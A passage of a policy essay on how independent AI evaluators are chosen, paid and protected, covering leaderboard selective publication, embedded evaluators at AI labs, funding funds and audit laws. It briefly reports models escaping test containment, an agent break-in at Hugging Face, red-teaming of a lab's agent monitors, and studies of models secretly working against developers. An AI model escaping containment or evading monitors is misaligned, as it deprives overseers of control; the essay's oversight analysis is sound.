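New votes reduce the selection effect because the developer could not have seen them when it chose which version to release. The 20-point advantage falls to about 10 if the Arena combines equal numbers of old and new votes, and disappears if it drops the old ones. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 it recalculated several scores for Claude Fable 5 using only votes from that month onwards. The policy does not commit the Arena to doing this for every model tested in advance.

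The Arena did not adopt the paper's main recommendations, which were to publish every version's score and set a public limit on the number of versions, for example three at a time. As of October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let developers withdraw unreleased models, receive their results privately and obtain users' conversations from the tests. The Arena is now a business, and according to Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, some of the developers it ranks pay it for private evaluations.

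### Why the remedies differ

Fixing any one of undisclosed funding, access to test items and selective publication does not fix the others. If Epoch had named OpenAI from the start, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, but OpenAI would still have had the answers. Withholding the questions and answers from OpenAI would have prevented that, but a developer could still test 27 versions on questions it had never seen and publish the best score. Addressing selective publication requires either a rule, agreed before testing, that the organiser will publish every result, or a fresh test of the version the developer chooses.

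Neither dispute proves that a company cheated. OpenAI may have kept its promise, and Meta used an option that the Arena allowed. The disputes also don't prove that the leading models were worse than their rivals, since a strong model can have an unfair advantage too.

Selective publication could also hide a risk in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a developer may prefer a low score. Suppose the invented developer tested ten equally capable versions of its model, each on a different set of 100 laboratory questions. If their true level was 57 per cent, each score would have a standard error of about 5 points, and the lowest of the ten would be about 49 on average. The developer could accurately report that score, which would be just below the threshold of 50.

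## How outside evaluators are chosen, paid and protected from interference

If the invented developer reported only the lowest of its ten scores, an outsider could correct the record only if they knew about the other nine and were free to publish them. The developer would normally choose that outsider. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that AI companies control the terms whether they invite evaluators or pay them. Invited evaluators may face limits on what they can report, and paid ones may have a conflict of interest.

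### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on common terms. Several formed the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, promised a new standard for independent evaluations in *AI Evaluator Forum*, its invitation to the network's launch in San Diego. Early adopters of the standard, called AEF-1, include METR, SecureBio and Transluce. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies each of the standard's five parts.

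AEF-1 begins with access and resources. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools, settings and safeguards, and for another version without filters or safety training. SecureBio's public reports list the versions it had for each test and warn readers if its access was too limited to judge some ability or safeguard. An evaluator can't force a company to grant access, but these disclosures can keep readers from mistaking a shallow test for a thorough one.

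SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no money from others, and it discloses which in every public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it does not let developers control its work through money or management. These conflict-of-interest rules deal well with outright bribes but do less about an evaluator's hope of repeat business, because a client who pays the same fee for good and bad results can still hire someone else next time.

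AEF-1 also requires evaluators to control their own analysis. SecureBio chooses its methods, interprets the evidence and writes its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information. Companies seem fairly willing to let evaluators choose their methods. OpenAI describes its work with independent labs as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods.

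Under the part on disclosure, SecureBio reports which tests it ran, the harness, tools and settings it used, and how long it had the model. This covers much of what developers should report under STREAM. SecureBio also plans to say which of its tests are private, shared with collaborators or public.

The last part covers sensitive information. SecureBio withholds material that could help an attacker or is protected intellectual property. It judges the hazard using a reference set called BioTIER, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. Developers may not remove results because they are unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. The invented developer could therefore ask an evaluator to delete the name of an unreleased search tool, but not the score of 57 that the tool made possible.

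SecureBio has added its own rules. It keeps held-out questions, doesn't give companies the answers to its private tests (OpenAI had most of the answers to FrontierMath), and reports only overall scores so that developers can't tune a model to particular questions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that the company can't quote SecureBio's findings out of context.

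Some evidence will always stay private, but an evaluator can tell readers when it has relied on it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of an Anthropic risk report. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where this material informed its conclusions, so that readers could tell which conclusions depend on evidence they cannot check.

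### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who test a model through an outside connection can see how it answers, but not whether the developer properly monitors its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends giving independent evaluators similar access to an employee's, including internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspectors.

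METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

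In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Within days, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets out five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
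- **Several views.** Each company brings in more than one organisation, with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators describe their methods, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. Companies get a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
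- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators are reasonably safe from retaliatory lawsuits and can rely on their funding even after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and rooms as senior employees doing similar work, and can talk to staff alone. Companies may make exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Some of the signatories run or work for evaluation groups, so they also gain from steady funding and from a rule that excludes competitors with other business at AI companies. The rule is still sensible, because a consultancy that sells a company's products is poorly placed to tell the public that those products are unsafe.

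### What Anthropic has agreed

Anthropic's arrangement with METR has come closest to meeting these conditions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams by 15 October. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was redacted.

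METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The Forum's letter makes an exception for customer data but not for architecture. A company has a commercial reason to keep its model's architecture secret, but evaluators may need to know it to judge some risks, such as whether the company could still read the model's reasoning.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access.

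SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider wider access and publication rights afterwards. The arrangement is in tension with SecureBio's principles, under which SecureBio decides what its public reports contain. SecureBio may not have broken those principles, because they apply to assessments of models and this is a review of a company's document. But if one of the groups that wrote AEF-1 has agreed to publish only with a company's approval, a newer evaluator will find it hard to refuse the same condition.

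Anthropic named Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for this work and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. That looks like the kind of commercial tie the Forum's letter rules out. Faculty may still do useful work, particularly in finding faults for Anthropic to fix, but the public should give its reassurance less weight than METR's.

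These terms followed a dispute over who would control the reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

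### What OpenAI has agreed

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, a voluntary safety agreement that it and five other companies had signed in September. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

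| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Cannot freely publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | Covers one training run, though METR had proposed a broad survey |
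| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Lasts six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to find and fix faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

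The rule on conversations with employees is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistaken memory published as fact. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning that nobody wrote down, readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

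Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The engagements are brief, and the assessors can't read the company's internal chat and can speak to only a limited set of staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That gap seems the most serious, because embedded evaluators, unlike outside testers, can examine the company's conduct. OpenAI describes these projects as the first phase, with further assessments to follow.

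Employees also have to feel safe talking to the evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation by the company, but those conditions would be much less useful if the employees with the most to report stayed silent.

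### The companies' concerns

AI companies' main concern about outside evaluators is protecting proprietary information. Reuters reports that they worry evaluators will take it to rivals. One proposed safeguard is to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another would bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Staff are likely to speak less openly if a colleague sits in on their interviews, so METR has proposed private ones. Banning evaluators from working at two companies would be a heavy burden in such a small field. METR, for example, is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. The ban would do less harm if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations, but a small group might then run out of people. Charnock and colleagues suggest other precautions, including background checks, limits on what evaluators can take out of the building,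 separation from unrelated work, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor.

Companies also worry that evaluators might uncover wrongdoing and so expose them to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how to publish findings, remove sensitive details and respond to a court that demands documents. Such agreements can prevent accidental disclosures, but a true finding could still damage the company. An assessment that removed that risk would be of little use to anyone else.

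The demand on staff time is easier to reduce. Developers must find records, arrange access and answer questions, often while preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues propose standard contracts and a designated person at the company to coordinate the work. The investigation at OpenAI shows how much preparation matters. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

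The concern about unsafe test environments became more pressing in August, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners. Some cyber tests deliberately weaken a model's safeguards, and in these incidents the test setup and the model's growing abilities together let its activity go beyond the intended boundaries. A developer can reasonably refuse to give such a model to a small organisation that can't contain it.

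Charnock and colleagues argue that testing on the company's premises allows stronger physical security than remote access does. That helps prevent theft and accidental leaks. But models have also escaped from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran themselves, so moving a test into a developer's building does not make it safe. Whoever runs the test needs proper containment, so any rule requiring it should cover developers as well as outside evaluators.

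### Who pays evaluators now

METR says it doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with access and tokens, though, and the tokens can be a substantial gift because long tasks use so many. Donors cover METR's other costs, but few organisations can count on enough donations to test every important model.

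Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a company. After the investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They disclosed this and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also acknowledged, to their credit, that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. They would have had less reason to worry if companies could not turn evaluators away.

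### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where some industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 plants, about half of which stayed under the old rules.

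For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technicians then went to randomly chosen plants and repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements (these repeats are called back-checks). In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that lets researchers combine different pollutants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

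The reform made the reports more accurate, and because plants could no longer buy a good reading, it also gave them a reason to reduce their emissions. But since the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their revenue or the number of models they release. The fund could then pay evaluators a fixed amount for each test, so they would not lose income by reporting unfavorable results.

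Random assignment is harder because evaluators have different expertise. SecureBio specialises in biology and Apollo in testing for deception, so a random draw between them would often select the wrong group. An organiser could draw only from groups qualified to test a particular risk. With six such groups, no developer could count on getting the most lenient one, but with two, the draw would add little. Some risks may well have that few qualified groups today.

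Back-checks could work if the developer kept the exact model that the evaluator had tested. Suppose a checker repeats a fifth of an evaluator's results, chosen at random. If the evaluator has falsified ten results, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89.$$

But a specialist group may publish only a few results a year. If just one is false, the chance of checking it is 20 per cent. AI back-checks would therefore have to cover a larger share of results, which would be expensive for uplift studies and long agentic tasks.

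The checker would also have to be free to change the setup. If an evaluator tested the invented developer's model with a plain prompt and no tools, repeating the test under the same conditions would again give a score of about 41 and make the evaluator look reliable. Only a checker using a stronger harness would get the score of 57. Even so, the evaluator's low score might be due to carelessness or lack of time rather than dishonesty.

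Gujarat's auditors measured a physical quantity and compared it with a legal limit, but there is no comparable measurement of danger for AI. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make sure we can learn much from test results beyond the settings tested. A poor test remains invalid even though better incentives can make an evaluator report its findings honestly.

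Plants also had to admit an auditor, and the state regulator could punish serious polluters. An American AI company that dislikes an evaluator can often decline to invite it back, and the Frontier Model Forum treats outside assessment as something developers use "where appropriate". Paying evaluators from a fund and choosing them at random would do little good if a company could refuse the one chosen.

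### A common fund or public money

Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a joint AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. The Forum has some experience of this because it already manages the AI Safety Fund. The members could start without waiting for a law.

A joint fund protects an evaluator from retaliation by one client, but it could make the evaluator dependent on all of them. If the companies on the Forum's board could decide who received money, the others might also oppose funding a group that had embarrassed one of them. The fund would need managers whom the companies could not replace, and those managers, rather than the tested company, would have to choose the evaluator.

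The Federation of American Scientists has proposed adding assessors from federally funded research centres, who would not be paid by AI companies. They would depend on the government instead, which could be a problem if an administration wanted favourable results for American models. Because the proposal concerns classified cyber tests, officials would probably also decide what the public could read.

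### Assurance levels and accreditation

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves rather than how dangerous the model is.

At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can usually judge only a particular system. They might confirm that the invented developer's model scores 57 without knowing whether the company had tested nine other versions. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. They could interview staff and look at records of the other nine tests.

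Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The scale could prevent a company from presenting a week of outside testing as a full audit. It doesn't solve the problem of payment, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and call for urgent work on alternatives. In the meantime, they want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could withdraw an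 auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

People from METR, Apollo, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company helped write this proposal, and most of these organisations could gain work from the audits it proposes. The Decoder reported in January that AVERI had raised $7.5 million from donors including the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage says these employees want more accountability. That is plausible, and gifts from individuals give their employers no formal control, but AVERI should disclose the size of these gifts.

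### Bills, laws and the White House accord

In the version that legislators debated in spring 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and withdraw those designations. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their AI, which would have encouraged developers to seek certification. But several such bodies would have competed for the same few customers, so the most lenient might have won the most business unless the Attorney General intervened.

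AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about them. This would have made it easier to identify auditors with a bad record, but the company being audited would still have hired the auditor.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to check that they comply with the law, including its requirement to publish a safety framework. The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force. Its signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord does not specify how that evaluator should work.

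The table compares these arrangements with the reformed audits in Gujarat. Where a proposal doesn't say who pays the evaluator, the table lists whoever hires the evaluator as the assumed payer.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Auditor reports to the regulator | Not the plant |
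| Joint company fund | The fund, if companies give up the choice | AI companies together | Depends on the fund's terms | The fund's managers |
| Federally funded centres | Government | Government | Government, for classified work | Government |
| AVERI's proposal | Company, from accredited auditors | Company, until there is an alternative | Auditor and company, with redactions | Company, within standard terms; an oversight body can withdraw accreditation |
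| SB 813 (2025 version) | Company, from bodies the state designates | Company | Certifying body reports to the state | Company can go elsewhere; Attorney General can withdraw designation |
| AB 1405 (2025 version) | Company, from enrolled auditors | Company | Auditor reports to the company | Company |
| SB 315 | Company | Company | Company must publish its framework | Company, if it hires another auditor |
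| White House accord | Company | Company | Not specified | Company |

In most of these arrangements, the company still selects the evaluator and can replace it. Accreditation helps to exclude incompetent auditors, and a legal duty to be audited every year stops a company from avoiding audits, but a developer can still choose the most agreeable qualified auditor. A legislature could address this by combining an annual duty like the one in Illinois with payment from a common fund and random selection from accredited auditors, once there were enough of them to make random selection meaningful.

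The auditor would also need a demanding standard to check against. Under a law that lets developers set their own thresholds, the invented developer could raise its threshold from 50 to 70 per cent, publish the change and follow it. Even a fully independent auditor would then have to report that the company had complied.
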